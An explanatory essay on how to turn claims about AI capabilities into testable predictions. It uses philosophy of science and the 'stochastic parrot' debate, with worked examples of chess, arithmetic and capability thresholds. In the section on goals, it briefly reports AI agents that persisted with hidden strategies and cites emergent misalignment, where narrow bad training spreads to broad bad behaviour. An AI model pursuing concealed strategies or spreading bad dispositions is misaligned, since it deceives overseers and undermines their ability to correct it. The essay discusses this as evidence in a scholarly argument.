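# What observations would confirm or refute a belief about AI capabilities

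## What it means for a belief about an AI system to predict something

People who build, use and regulate artificial intelligence disagree about what it can do. Some say that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only repeat patterns from their training text. Others say that the models reason, and some say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, already exists. Each of these at least looks like a capability claim, which is a statement that a system can or cannot do a kind of task, or will be able to by some date.

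One way to examine a claim about an AI system's capabilities is to ask what someone who believes it expects to observe if it is true, and what would surprise them. Philosophers developed several versions of this standard between the 1870s and the 1950s, for purposes unrelated to computers. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), an essay by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents a later version that is familiar to many people who write about AI risk.

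### Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky begins with the old riddle about a tree that falls in a forest where nobody hears it. One person says that it makes a sound because it vibrates the air. Another says that it doesn't because no brain processes the vibrations as hearing. If they walked into the forest, they would not expect to find the trunk in different places. They would also expect the same recording from a device left beside the tree, and the same trace from an electroencephalograph, which measures electrical activity in the brain, attached to anyone in the world. An anticipated experience is a specific observation that a belief leads its holder to expect. The two people have the same anticipated experiences but disagree about what to call "sound".

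A dispute about a chatbot can work the same way. Suppose Ada says that a certain chatbot knows chess and Ben says that it doesn't. Both predict that in its next twenty games it will play standard openings, make an occasional illegal move once the position becomes unusual, and lose to any decent club player. Ada says it "knows" chess because most of its moves are legal and some are good. Ben disagrees because nobody who knew the game would try to move a bishop that had already been captured. They could watch all twenty games and be no closer to agreement. Yudkowsky argues that people who can't find any difference in what they anticipate are probably arguing about labels.

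Ada can make her claim testable by making it more specific. Suppose she means that the chatbot keeps track of where the pieces are, and she predicts that it will choose a legal move in at least 90 of 100 unfamiliar positions that she sets up. Ben, who thinks that it recalls stretches of published games, predicts fewer than 50. A score of 95 would count against Ben's view, 30 against Ada's, and 70 against both.

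A belief can help predict what someone will see or hear without being an expectation about sights or sounds. Yudkowsky rejects the rule that only sensory expectations count as beliefs, because the world contains much that nobody senses directly, such as the atoms in a brick. He imagines someone who drops a bowling ball from a tall building and wants to predict what a clock will show when the ball crashes. The person needs to believe that gravity accelerates a falling body at 9.8 metres per second squared and that the building is about 120 metres tall. Neither belief describes a sight or sound, but together, through the formula t = √(2h/g), they give a fall time of √(240/9.8), or about 4.9 seconds. If the clock's second hand is at 12 when the ball is dropped, it will be at 1 when the crash comes.

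That calculation leaves out air resistance and the third of a second the sound takes to travel back up to the roof. Anyone who relies on it assumes that these make no difference to the tick. This is an auxiliary assumption, which is a further assumption needed to derive a prediction from a claim. Ada makes several, for instance that the chatbot can read the notation she uses for the positions, and that nothing in the software cuts off its answer before it names a move.

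The opposite danger is a belief that no chain of inference connects to observation. Yudkowsky's historical example is phlogiston, the substance that alchemists in his account believed to cause fire. They connected phlogiston to the campfire after they had seen the campfire, so the belief gave them no prediction in advance. His invented example is a student whose English professor teaches that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is a "retropositional author", as the "alienated resublimation" in his books reveals. The professor can explain retropositionality and resublimation only in terms of each other. The student can pass a quiz on this and still have no idea what to expect on opening one of the novels. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" because they connect only to each other. Some claims about AI are circular in the same way. Someone might say that a model lacks genuine intelligence, explain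 "genuine" as the kind that involves true comprehension, and then explain true comprehension as what a genuinely intelligent being has. A listener would still have no idea which tasks the model will fail.

Yudkowsky thinks it is even better to ask what must *not* happen. He gives the example of *élan vital*, a vital force that some thinkers once used to explain living things, and asks what that belief does not allow. If a person has no answer, their belief fits every possible observation. It therefore makes sense to define a belief's empirical content as the set of possible observations it rules out or makes unlikely. Claims that sound alike can differ greatly in how much they exclude. If a chatbot plays 100 games against one opponent, there are 101 possible win counts, from 0 to 100. "It will win at least once" excludes only one of them, while "It will win between 40 and 45 games" allows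 six and excludes 95. The narrower forecast is much easier to refute and therefore more informative.

### Peirce, the verification criterion and Popper

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American philosopher who first defended pragmatism, proposed an early form of this idea in the 1870s. According to his pragmatic maxim, our whole conception of a thing is our conception of the practically relevant effects it would have. In his example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008), calling something hard means that many other substances will not scratch it. Peirce also applied the maxim to the Catholic doctrine that wine becomes blood. He argued that people mean by "wine" something with certain effects on the senses, so it is jargon to say that a liquid has all of those effects but is really blood.

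Peirce ranked this sort of clarity above the ability to use a word or define it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* uses gravity as an example. A person who walks without falling over has an unreflective grasp of gravity, and a person who can define it as a force that attracts objects to a point understands it better. To meet the standard of the maxim, a person must also know what follows from the concept in practice.

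Peirce's friend William James applied the method in 1907 to a quarrel much like the one about the tree. A man runs round a tree while a squirrel on the far side of the trunk moves just as fast, so that the trunk is always between them. James's companions disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "round" means passing from north of the squirrel to the east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing from the squirrel's front to its right side, back and left side. Once the companions say which meaning they intend, they have nothing left to argue about.

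The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers around Moritz Schlick, turned the idea into a criterion of meaning. These logical positivists held that a statement has cognitive meaning only if someone could in principle verify it. A. J. Ayer introduced the doctrine to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He accepted its consequence for ethics, which the anthology *Logical Positivism* summarises as the view that moral utterances are pseudo-propositions that express feelings and stir similar feelings in others. Later writers have sometimes traced the doctrine to Peirce, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his maxim as a tool for clarifying meaning and locates his theory of meaning in his work on signs.

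Karl Popper, a philosopher who knew the Vienna Circle and disagreed with it, wanted instead to know what separated Einstein's physics from the psychoanalysis of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, as he recalled in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1957). In 1919 he described a child's case to Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his experience of a thousand cases, and Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to them.

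Popper was troubled that no case could have counted against Freud's or Adler's theories. A Freudian can say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it suffers from repression, and that a man who dies trying to save the child has achieved sublimation. Adler's theory explains both men by their feelings of inferiority. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the Sun would appear slightly displaced in photographs of an eclipse, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition could have found that they were not. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, and that a theory is better the more outcomes it rules out.

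Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) defines this precisely in terms of basic statements, which are all conceivable singular statements of fact, such as "there is a black swan on this lake now". A theory is falsifiable if it divides these statements into two non-empty classes: those it contradicts, called its potential falsifiers, and those it permits. The theory implies that its potential falsifiers are false, but implies nothing about whether the permitted statements are true. For example, "This chatbot will lose every game to a grandmaster" contradicts any report of a win or a draw, but doesn't specify how the chatbot will lose. Most claims about AI systems make some observations unlikely without ruling them out, because even a strong player sometimes plays badly. This is why the definition of empirical content includes the words "or makes unlikely". Statisticians measure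 this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if a rival claim is true.

Popper proposed falsifiability to mark off empirical science, and he complained of a "legend" that he had offered it as a new criterion of meaning. He thought that theories outside science could be illuminating and could later become testable. The three positions therefore treat the professor's claim about the retropositional novelist differently. A strict verificationist would call it nonsense. Popper would call it unscientific but possibly worth developing. Yudkowsky's essay describes a habit of thought for the student, who should ask what the novelist's books will be like and drop the belief if no answer comes.

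### Objections and replies

The verification criterion, that only verifiable statements are meaningful, is meaningless on its own terms because nobody can verify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists this among Popper's reasons for rejecting it. The criterion also sorted ordinary statements badly. "All swans are white" fails because no number of white swans can finally verify it, although one black swan would refute it, while "unicorns exist" passes even though no search could show it to be false. According to the notebook entry *Logical Positivism*, the positivists' successive versions of the principle had to avoid being vague, excluding everything interesting, or letting absolutely anything through, and none succeeded. The prefaces Ayer added to later editions of his book record these failed attempts.

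These failures do not count against a rule offered as a convention or as advice rather than as a truth about meaning. Popper described his methodological rules as conventions, like the rules of chess, and asked readers to judge them by whether they proved fruitful. Yudkowsky's question is advice of the same kind, and people who ask it can see for themselves whether their arguments make progress. *A defense of logical positivism (yes, really)* (2013), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, suggests that even the positivists' criterion may survive as a rough guide to what people can usefully debate. However, someone who treats the standard as advice can no longer tell an opponent that his claim is nonsense, only that she does not know what to look for.

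Yudkowsky argued that a statement can be meaningful even if it can't be tested, in *No Logical Positivist I*, his August 2008 reply to a critic who had accused him of reinventing logical positivism. His example was the claim that a sphere of chocolate cake, one foot across, formed by chance at the centre of the Sun on 1 August 2008 and dissolved almost at once. He could think of no experiment that would show whether this had happened, yet he called the claim meaningful and almost certainly false. People know from experience what cake is, what the Sun is and how to date an event, and their well-tested general beliefs make hydrogen and helium far more probable there than cake. Similarly, he believes that a spaceship still exists after it crosses the cosmological horizon, beyond which no signal can return. He is more sceptical when a literary critic finds "post-colonial alienation" in Shakespeare,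 because that general concept may have no connection to any experience, and the critic needs to explain what it means.

Some positivists could have accepted more of this than Yudkowsky implies. Schlick argued in 1936 that verification need only be logically possible, so a sentence about the dark side of the Moon has meaning whether or not anyone can build a ship to go there. Likewise, an imaginary observer who could stand the Sun's heat could look for the cake. The disagreement is therefore partly about how strict a positivism Yudkowsky was attacking, but the practical lesson for AI is the same on either reading. Ada's claim that a chatbot keeps track of a chessboard may be true even though nobody sees it do so in the way anyone can see it print a move. But she still needs to give Ben some connection, however indirect, between the unseen process and the moves.

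Beliefs have uses other than prediction: they can comfort people, win them friends, or make them try harder at a task they believe is possible. James sometimes wrote as if the practical consequences of a proposition included such effects on the believer, so that if religious faith makes someone feel better, this helps to clarify what "God exists" means. Peirce counted only general patterns in how things behave and in what it is then rational to do, and his restriction is sounder for capability claims. The staff of a start-up may work harder because they believe that their model will soon write reliable software, but their effort is evidence about the staff rather than about the model. Anyone who recommends a belief for its benefits is also predicting that people who hold it will get those benefits.

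The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that statements about the world are tested against experience "only as a corporate body", so it is misleading to speak of the empirical content of a single statement. When a prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of a person's beliefs is wrong. She can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others, if necessary by claiming that she hallucinated. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued in 1906 that no experiment could decisively settle which of two theories is right. The claim that a theory often cannot be tested in isolation is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis. For example, if investigators use general relativity to predict the motion of Mercury and then measure something else, they can blame the theory, but they can equally blame an instrument, the physics its makers relied on, or a colleague's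 mistake.

Popper granted that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because a defender can always call the results unreliable or the discrepancy merely apparent. In his view, refuting a theory takes a reproducible effect, not just a few stray observations. Even a report of an observation remains open to challenge, and testing stops when researchers decide to accept one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts how he compared this decision to the verdict of a jury, which settles a question of fact by agreement under rules and which a court may later overturn.

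Popper's remedy is to let a defender add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system easier to refute. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, they kept the laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They used this assumption to calculate where the planet must be, and they discovered Neptune in 1846. His example of the opposite conduct is Marxism. Its followers had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself, and when it persisted they could blame counter-revolutionaries without specifying which actions they meant or what anyone should expect next.

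Ada and Ben can use the same rule. Suppose the chatbot finds a legal move in only 30 of the 100 positions. Ada may reply that it keeps track of the board but misreads her notation. If she adds that it will reach 90 once she types each position as a plain list of pieces and squares, she has made a new prediction that could turn out false, much as the astronomers did. If she says only that the chatbot was not showing what it can do, she has withdrawn what her claim predicted.

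Quine's warning still means that Ada and Ben have to change how they talk about that content. The claim "it keeps track of the board" rules out nothing by itself. It rules out a score of 30 only when combined with certain assumptions about the notation, the software and the choice of positions, and Ada can reject that conclusion if she doesn't accept those assumptions. Quine did allow that some statements are especially "germane" to particular experiences, meaning that in practice people are more likely to revise those statements than others when the experience goes against them. If Ada and Ben share their auxiliary assumptions, a low score counts against her claim about the board. If they don't, she can blame the notation, he can blame the chatbot, and they cannot tell from the score alone who is right.

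## Finding out which claim is being made

Ada and Ben could test their disagreement about chess only after Ada explained what she meant by "knows". Public arguments about language models often skip this step. The best-known example is the phrase "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance. The linguist Emily M. Bender introduced it with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in a 2021 conference paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

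Most of that paper is about other matters, which Bender (2025) listed in a lecture as the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models, badly documented training data, and synthetic text that misleads people. But its famous sentence describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning".

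Bender's later remarks don't all make the same claim. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, a public radio piece, she says the phrase "stochastic parrot" is a way to make vivid that these systems do not understand. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, a college newspaper's report of a lecture, quotes her saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions.

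Taken literally, the remark about chance is easy to test. A model that guesses should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right, and it has less than one chance in a million of getting 50. Current models do far better than that on many exams. But Bender may mean that training rewards likely text whether or not it is true, so that true answers are a lucky by-product, and even a score of 99 would not refute that claim.

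### Seven claims under one name

David Manheim's *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, separates seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot" and gives a verdict on each.

| Claim | What it rules out | What people have observed | Could an observation count against it? | Manheim's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Markovian:** the model only follows statistics about which tokens (words or pieces of words) come after which | Sensible answers to prompts unlike anything in the training text | Sensible answers to many new prompts | Yes | Dead |
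| **Unreasoning:** the model lacks the internal operations that make up reasoning | Depends on the operation; on a purely functional reading, reliable answers to unfamiliar problems | Better and better answers to such problems | Yes, if the critic names the operation | Ill or dead |
| **Optimization-artifact:** its competence is a brittle surface pattern left by training | Steady performance on problems unlike the training data | Sharp falls in older models, expert-level mathematics in newer ones | Yes, once the critic says how large a fall counts | Ill or dead |
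| **Frozen-knowledge:** it cannot revise its beliefs after training | Use of a rule or fact that it first meets after training | Models use new rules and facts from the prompt | Yes, unless the critic says that such use is not real revision | Dead |
| **Social-normative:** it cannot answer for what it says, so it does not take part in giving reasons | No output; only its acceptance as a party that people hold to its word | Society has not given models this role | Yes, but from courts and customs rather than from tests | Caged and unkillable |
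| **Teleological:** it has no goals of its own | Pursuit of one aim by changing means | Some agents have persisted with hidden strategies | Yes, unless the critic says that such goals are not genuine | Ill |
| **Spiritual:** it lacks a non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Usually nothing | Nothing that bears on it | Usually not | Unkillable |

By Manheim's reading, the 2021 paper combines the unreasoning, optimization-artifact and social-normative claims. Several of his verdicts depend on how one words the claim.

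He considers the Markovian claim refuted because transformers, the networks behind current language models, build rich internal representations. In mathematics, however, a Markov chain of order *n* is any process in which the probabilities for the next item depend only on the last *n* items, however those probabilities are produced. A model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that reads at most the last 1,000 tokens therefore qualifies, with *n* = 1,000. Such a model cannot be a table of counts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000, or about 10^4,699, possible sequences of that length. People have written only a tiny fraction of them, so the table would be blank for almost every long prompt. It is therefore false that this model looks up what usually came next. It is still a Markov chain, but that claim rules out very little.

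*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) gives a small example against parroting. A model trained only to predict text answers 12 when prompted with "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". It has picked up the rule a + b + 1, although 11 is almost certainly the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text. This refutes the claim that the model merely repeats the most common continuation of the last few symbols. It doesn't refute the claim that the model predicts the most likely continuation of the whole prompt, because after those two examples 12 is the most likely continuation. But the model has to pick up the rule to predict 12, so the claim that it "only predicts the next token" rules out much less than it seems to.

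The same example counts against the frozen-knowledge claim, since the model encountered the rule after its training had ended. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. Manheim contradicts himself about when it was discovered, writing both that it was known before the 2021 paper came out and that Bender and her co-authors could not have seen the evidence because it came later. OpenAI had described the ability in May 2020, when presenting its model GPT-3, ten months before the parrots paper. Manheim's verdict of "dead" is also too strong for one version of the claim. A standard model that learns an invented rule in one conversation cannot use it in the next unless the software around it has saved notes. Manheim cites newer work that he thinks removes this limit, but a reader of his post replied that the work concerned synthetic training text and automated research, and suggested other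 papers on models that do change their weights as they run.

### How brittle is brittle?

The optimization-artifact claim should be the easiest to test, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues report several relevant experiments. In Blocksworld, a planner must rearrange coloured blocks into a target pattern using a small set of moves. People without special training found a working plan for 78% of the problems, while GPT-4, the best of the models, did so for 35.6%. The experimenters then replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words or strings of characters, without changing the structure of the problems. Success fell to 0% without a worked example and 2% with one. Other researchers moved familiar tasks into unfamiliar settings, such as arithmetic in base 9, and found that models did clearly worse than usual but better than chance.

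These results count against the belief that GPT-4 had mastered planning. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so they cannot show that a 2026 model is brittle. Manheim points to more recent successes in contest and research mathematics. Those don't conclusively refute the claim either, because he never says how far a score may fall before the competence behind it counts as a surface pattern. The base-9 results fall between the two extremes, and both sides could cite them as support.

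Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues think that models extrapolate from regularities in their training data and that the prompt directs them to the relevant ones. They call this "context-directed extrapolation" and place it between parroting and the advanced reasoning that other researchers attribute to large models. They define reasoning using a scale from education on which remembering comes first, then understanding, then applying. A pupil who can explain what a verb is and recognise familiar ones understands the concept, while a linguist who works out the parts of speech of a newly discovered language applies it. They think models reach understanding, in this restricted sense, but not application. They infer that the models' abilities are predictable and will not grow without limit as training grows.

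This position is more precise than either slogan, but extrapolation can explain a success (the task was close enough to the training data) as easily as a failure (it was too far away). Its defenders have to say beforehand which tasks are close enough, or the position rules nothing out. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues accept that nobody can test for application without first excluding both memory and extrapolation. Companies often keep their training data confidential, so outsiders can rarely exclude memory. The view will be hard to refute until someone describes a success that would not count as extrapolation.

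### Claims about process, goals and standing

Manheim attributes a testable form of the unreasoning claim to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus thinks that reasoning requires explicit symbols, such as variables and rules, and that networks without them will fail to generalise systematically. Manheim agrees that this view is falsifiable, but he also writes that some demands for a particular internal process amount to the spiritual argument and can't be refuted. That is true only if the critic won't describe the process. If Marcus says what variables and rules would look like inside a network, researchers can search for them, and what they find can count for or against him even when the model's answers are all correct.

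Manheim lists the teleological claim as ill in his summary, but in the text he calls it dead if it is an empirical claim at all. His evidence includes emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others. This shows that a disposition can spread, which is weaker than showing that the model has a goal. An agent that tries another route to the same result when its first is blocked is better evidence of a goal. "Ill" therefore seems fairer than "dead". Anyone who still denies that such an agent has *genuine* goals is no longer making a prediction about what it will do.

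The social-normative claim is about a system's standing rather than its ability. If giving a reason means taking responsibility for it, then a system that nobody holds responsible does not give reasons, however good its arguments are. Manheim rightly says that engineers cannot refute this claim by building a better model. But a change in society could make part of it false, for instance if courts began to enforce promises against an AI system itself rather than its owner.

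He also says that serious critics do not hold the spiritual claim. Bender (2026) touches on a related subject in a lecture where she rejects a comparison between language models and Deafblind people. She objects that nobody has shown that models have internal lives, relationships and full personhood. She is not predicting exam results, and none would answer her objection. By contrast, someone who says that a machine without a soul will never write a joke that makes a stranger laugh has made a prediction that people can test whatever they believe about souls.

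### The octopus and the sum

One reader of Manheim's post thought his list left out an important claim, that words must connect to something outside language. Philosophers call this connection grounding. Bender and Koller made this claim their main argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a year before the parrots paper. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a link between linguistic form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that no system could learn meaning from form alone, even in principle.

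In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the replies so well that it cuts the cable and takes the place of one speaker. It handles small talk well. Then the other speaker describes a coconut catapult and asks how it works when her correspondent builds one. Later she writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks for help. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has no idea what coconuts, sticks or bears are.

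Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and printed the first five answers. One told the islander to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of its five continuations gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no answer. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

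Two commenters on a forum later disagreed about how much of the paper had failed. Both thought a correct answer to the sum had refuted it, and one said that models could already answer the paper's prompts in 2020. The other wondered what "pure" had meant, since a model can memorise the answer from its training text. Bender and Koller expected the model to get the sum wrong, so a correct answer counts against their prediction even if the model memorised it. A correct answer would not, by itself, show that the model can add.

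They disagreed more sharply about the octopus. The commenter who thought most of the paper had failed cited systems that connect a language model to images or to a robot. He argued that such systems work because the model has already learned a good deal about visible things from text alone. He added that the bear question has no single right answer, since the right response to an attack depends on the species, and that models answer correctly once the species is specified. Part of the disagreement was about what the octopus had read. The other commenter replied that an octopus that had read only trivial notes might well fail, as a child might, and his opponent answered that the islanders in the paper talk about much more than trivia.

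The systems with images are weaker evidence than they seem, because their developers train them on pictures paired with text, and Bender and Koller explicitly allow that a system might learn meaning from such data. They claim that a model trained on text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, could not answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" They also claim that a model trained on Java programs, without any record of what the programs do, could not work out a program's output. They call these tests "ridiculous" and unfair, and say that this is their point. The second commenter thought both claims were probably true but uninteresting, since nobody has to train a model that way. Even the Java code on public websites includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could get some meaning from these tests,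 but only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them.

### Predictions and definitions

Bender and Koller consider translation programs that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it could instead mean accurate translation does not require understanding.

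Someone who thinks the success contradicts the claim is reading the claim descriptively. On that reading, "a system trained only on text cannot understand language" is a prediction about what such systems will fail to do, and a success can refute it. On a definitional reading, the sentence is part of how its author defines "understand", and no success can refute it, because any task the system manages is taken not to have required understanding. Defining the word this way isn't dishonest, and Bender and Koller state their definition openly. But if a model lacks a grasp of meaning by definition, it doesn't follow that the model will get a sum wrong. That prediction also assumes that only a system with a grasp of meaning can do sums, which turned out to be false.

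Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, defended its phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2026 blog post. She applies it to language models, not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them. She uses "stochastic" to refer to the element of chance in how a model learns and produces text, and "parroting" to refer to its training, which rewards it for correctly predicting the next piece of a text. She doesn't mean that it repeats whole passages word for word. She also thinks the phrase helps keep people from assuming that fluent text comes from human-like thought.

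Manheim accepted the warning but doubted that the phrase was originally meant as one. He added that a model might reason even if its mechanism differs from a person's. Mitchell's version is easier to defend than most of the seven, partly because it includes no claim that a language model will fail at any particular task. Its main prediction is that people will tend to read too much into fluent text, which an experiment could test without settling what the model can do.

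Her distinction between models and systems also matters for older versions of the claim. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that the phrase dates from a time when fine-tuning, further training that fits a model to particular tasks, was at an early stage, and argues that today's models are nothing like those that had learned only to predict text. In *on flocks*, a post in the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, a writer who had used the parrot image stepped back from it when describing agentic systems, in which software lets models act through several steps. A critic may be right about a bare text predictor and wrong about the product a customer uses, so the two sides need to say which one they mean.

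### Is the dispute merely verbal?

Suppose Ben calls a chatbot a stochastic parrot and Ada says it reasons. A third person can find out whether they disagree about more than words by asking what each expects the chatbot to do. The questioner might invent a card game for the test, type its rules into the prompt, and ask the chatbot for a move in each of 100 positions. If Ada and Ben both expect about 80 legal moves, this test won't distinguish their views. They might still disagree about another test, so the questioner should ask each of them to name a result that would surprise them but not the other.

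Next she asks them to restate their claims without "parrot" or "reasons", or near-synonyms such as "understands", "thinks" and "genuine", which would bring back the same ambiguity. Ben might say, "It learned by predicting text, and nobody can hold it to a promise." Ada might say, "It can follow rules that nobody had written down before today." If each accepts the other's sentence, they were arguing about a label, as William James's companions were when they argued about whether a man goes "round" a squirrel.

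Ben and Ada may also still disagree. Ben might say that the score will drop below 40 if the cards have nonsense names, while Ada expects it to stay above 75. They then have a real dispute about what the chatbot can do, but a much narrower one than they started with.

The replacement may instead show that Ada and Ben disagree about something other than ability. Ben may agree with all of Ada's forecasts and still think that no company should let the chatbot negotiate a contract, because it can't be held accountable for its promises. Ada may think that the company's own liability is enough. More card games won't settle who should answer for the contract, but that disagreement isn't just about the meaning of a word either.

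Finding out which claim is being made is harder with a whole public than with two people. Manheim uses researcher Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for groups that share a slogan but mean different things by it. He warns that a critic who has lost on one version can move to another without admitting it. That does happen, but two critics who hold different versions are not an example of it. Even Bender and Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 paper together, have diverged. According to Manheim, Bender and Alex Hanna's 2025 book calls language models "souped-up autocomplete", while Mitchell's 2025 paper with other colleagues warns against autonomous agents whose abilities go far beyond parroting. To show that someone has shifted ground, one has to find both versions in that person's own statements. Defenders of AI also take a shortcut when they refute the claim about looking up words and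 then declare the whole parrot criticism refuted. This makes a weak man of the critics, since it treats a real but poor argument as if it were their best.

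## Writing the claim as a prediction

Once two people know which claim they disagree about, they still have to say what would happen if it were true. The word "can" makes this hard. Suppose Ada tells a software firm that a certain model can write programs from customers' requests. She hasn't said whether she means ten-line scripts or payroll systems, or whether the model may run its code and fix the errors. She also hasn't said how much the firm may spend on each request, how many attempts the model gets, or how many of the programs have to work. Ben can deny her claim while expecting the same results, because he has harder programs or fewer attempts in mind.

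Ada could write instead: "Take 100 requests that the firm received last month. Give the model a tool for running code, a budget of $5 and one attempt at each request. At least 80 of the programs will pass the firm's own tests." The firm could test this prediction within a day. If only 60 programs pass, the prediction is false. Ada may still think that the model can write programs in some looser sense, but she will have to say what that sense is.

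### What it takes to have an ability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a general definition of a capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* In their running example, a man named Kevin tries to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and a correct verdict is a success. The lighting and how long he can look are background conditions. For a language model, background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method for choosing among likely next tokens, and the software around the model.

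One correct verdict might be luck, and one mistake in a dark room wouldn't show that Kevin lacks the skill. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people who work on machine learning think a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably in at least one set of background conditions, which accounts for both cases. They object that this definition also counts coincidences as abilities. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model answers correctly without adding the numbers.

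Their "conditional analysis" deals with this by counting only the outputs in which the model was trying to do the task. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many queries whenever it tries. They count a model as "trying" if the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at the task, without assuming that the model wants anything. An evaluator can test whether a model is trying by changing the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that obeys the instruction about 57 fails this test, so the evaluator discards its answer and judges the ability by the remaining outputs.

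This procedure works badly for a model that hardly ever tries, because few outputs remain. If none remain, nothing can count against the claim that the model has the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs, and they suggest that she may then have to study the model's internal states. Their definition also makes it much easier to establish an ability than to rule one out. An evaluator can establish an ability by finding one good set of conditions, but to rule it out she would have to know that no prompt, tool or setting would help, and she can only try some of them.

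They don't say how often a model must succeed to count as reliable, because they think this depends on the task. People who worry about hate speech, for instance, may care whether a model produces it in any situation at all.

### Definitions with a threshold

Some definitions do include a number. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) count a capability as present if a model's average score over a range of questions and prompts is significantly above a chosen baseline and holds up when the wording changes slightly. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply thresholds to each problem separately. They call a problem feasible for a model if the model has at least a 1/8 chance of solving it in a single attempt, since eight attempts will then produce at least one correct answer on average. They treat the model as incapable of solving it if the probability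 is below about 2.3%, and call everything in between transitional.

Wang and colleagues say a problem is reliably solvable at the upper threshold, which is generous. At a success probability of exactly 1/8, all eight attempts fail (7/8)^8 of the time, or about 34%. The lower threshold is just as debatable. In one of their examples, a model has a 30% chance of getting each of five steps right, so its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3^5, or 0.24%. By their definition the model can't solve the problem, but with 2,000 attempts it would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

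This matters for the dispute over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones, gives models new capabilities or only brings out what they already had. In the five-step example, training might raise the chance of success from 30% to 70% on each step, and so from 0.24% to 17% on the whole problem. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because it crosses both of their thresholds. An opponent who thinks one success in 2,000 attempts is enough will say the model could already solve the problem. The two sides disagree only about what "capability" means, unless they also expect different results on problems that the untrained model never solves, however often it tries.

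### Four forms of claim

Different claims about ability call for different evidence.

| Form of claim | Example | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at least once | "This model can prove the theorem" | One success proves it | No finite number of failures |
| Can reliably | "This model solves at least 80% of problems like these" | A high success rate in a large sample | A success rate well below 80% in a large sample |
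| Cannot | "This model cannot prove the theorem" | Repeated failures, though they never prove it | One success |
| Will by a date | "Some model will prove the theorem by the end of 2028" | One success by then proves it | The date passes without a success |

"Cannot" is the riskiest of these claims, because a single success refutes it. It is safer to say that a model can do something at least once, because you can answer every failure by asking for another attempt. People who say "cannot" often mean "cannot reliably", which one success doesn't refute, but they need to say so before the success happens.

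"Can at least once" is also nearly empty if there is no limit on attempts. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a proof of the theorem. If it chooses from 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 20-token answer is about 1 in 10^94, and few people would say that it "can" give that answer. Adding a limit makes the claim testable, because "It will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts" is false if all 1,000 fail.

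A deadline helps in a similar way, but it may pass without a success just because nobody tried. It is clearer to predict that somebody will publicly demonstrate a success by that date. That prediction is false if nobody does, even if nobody tried.

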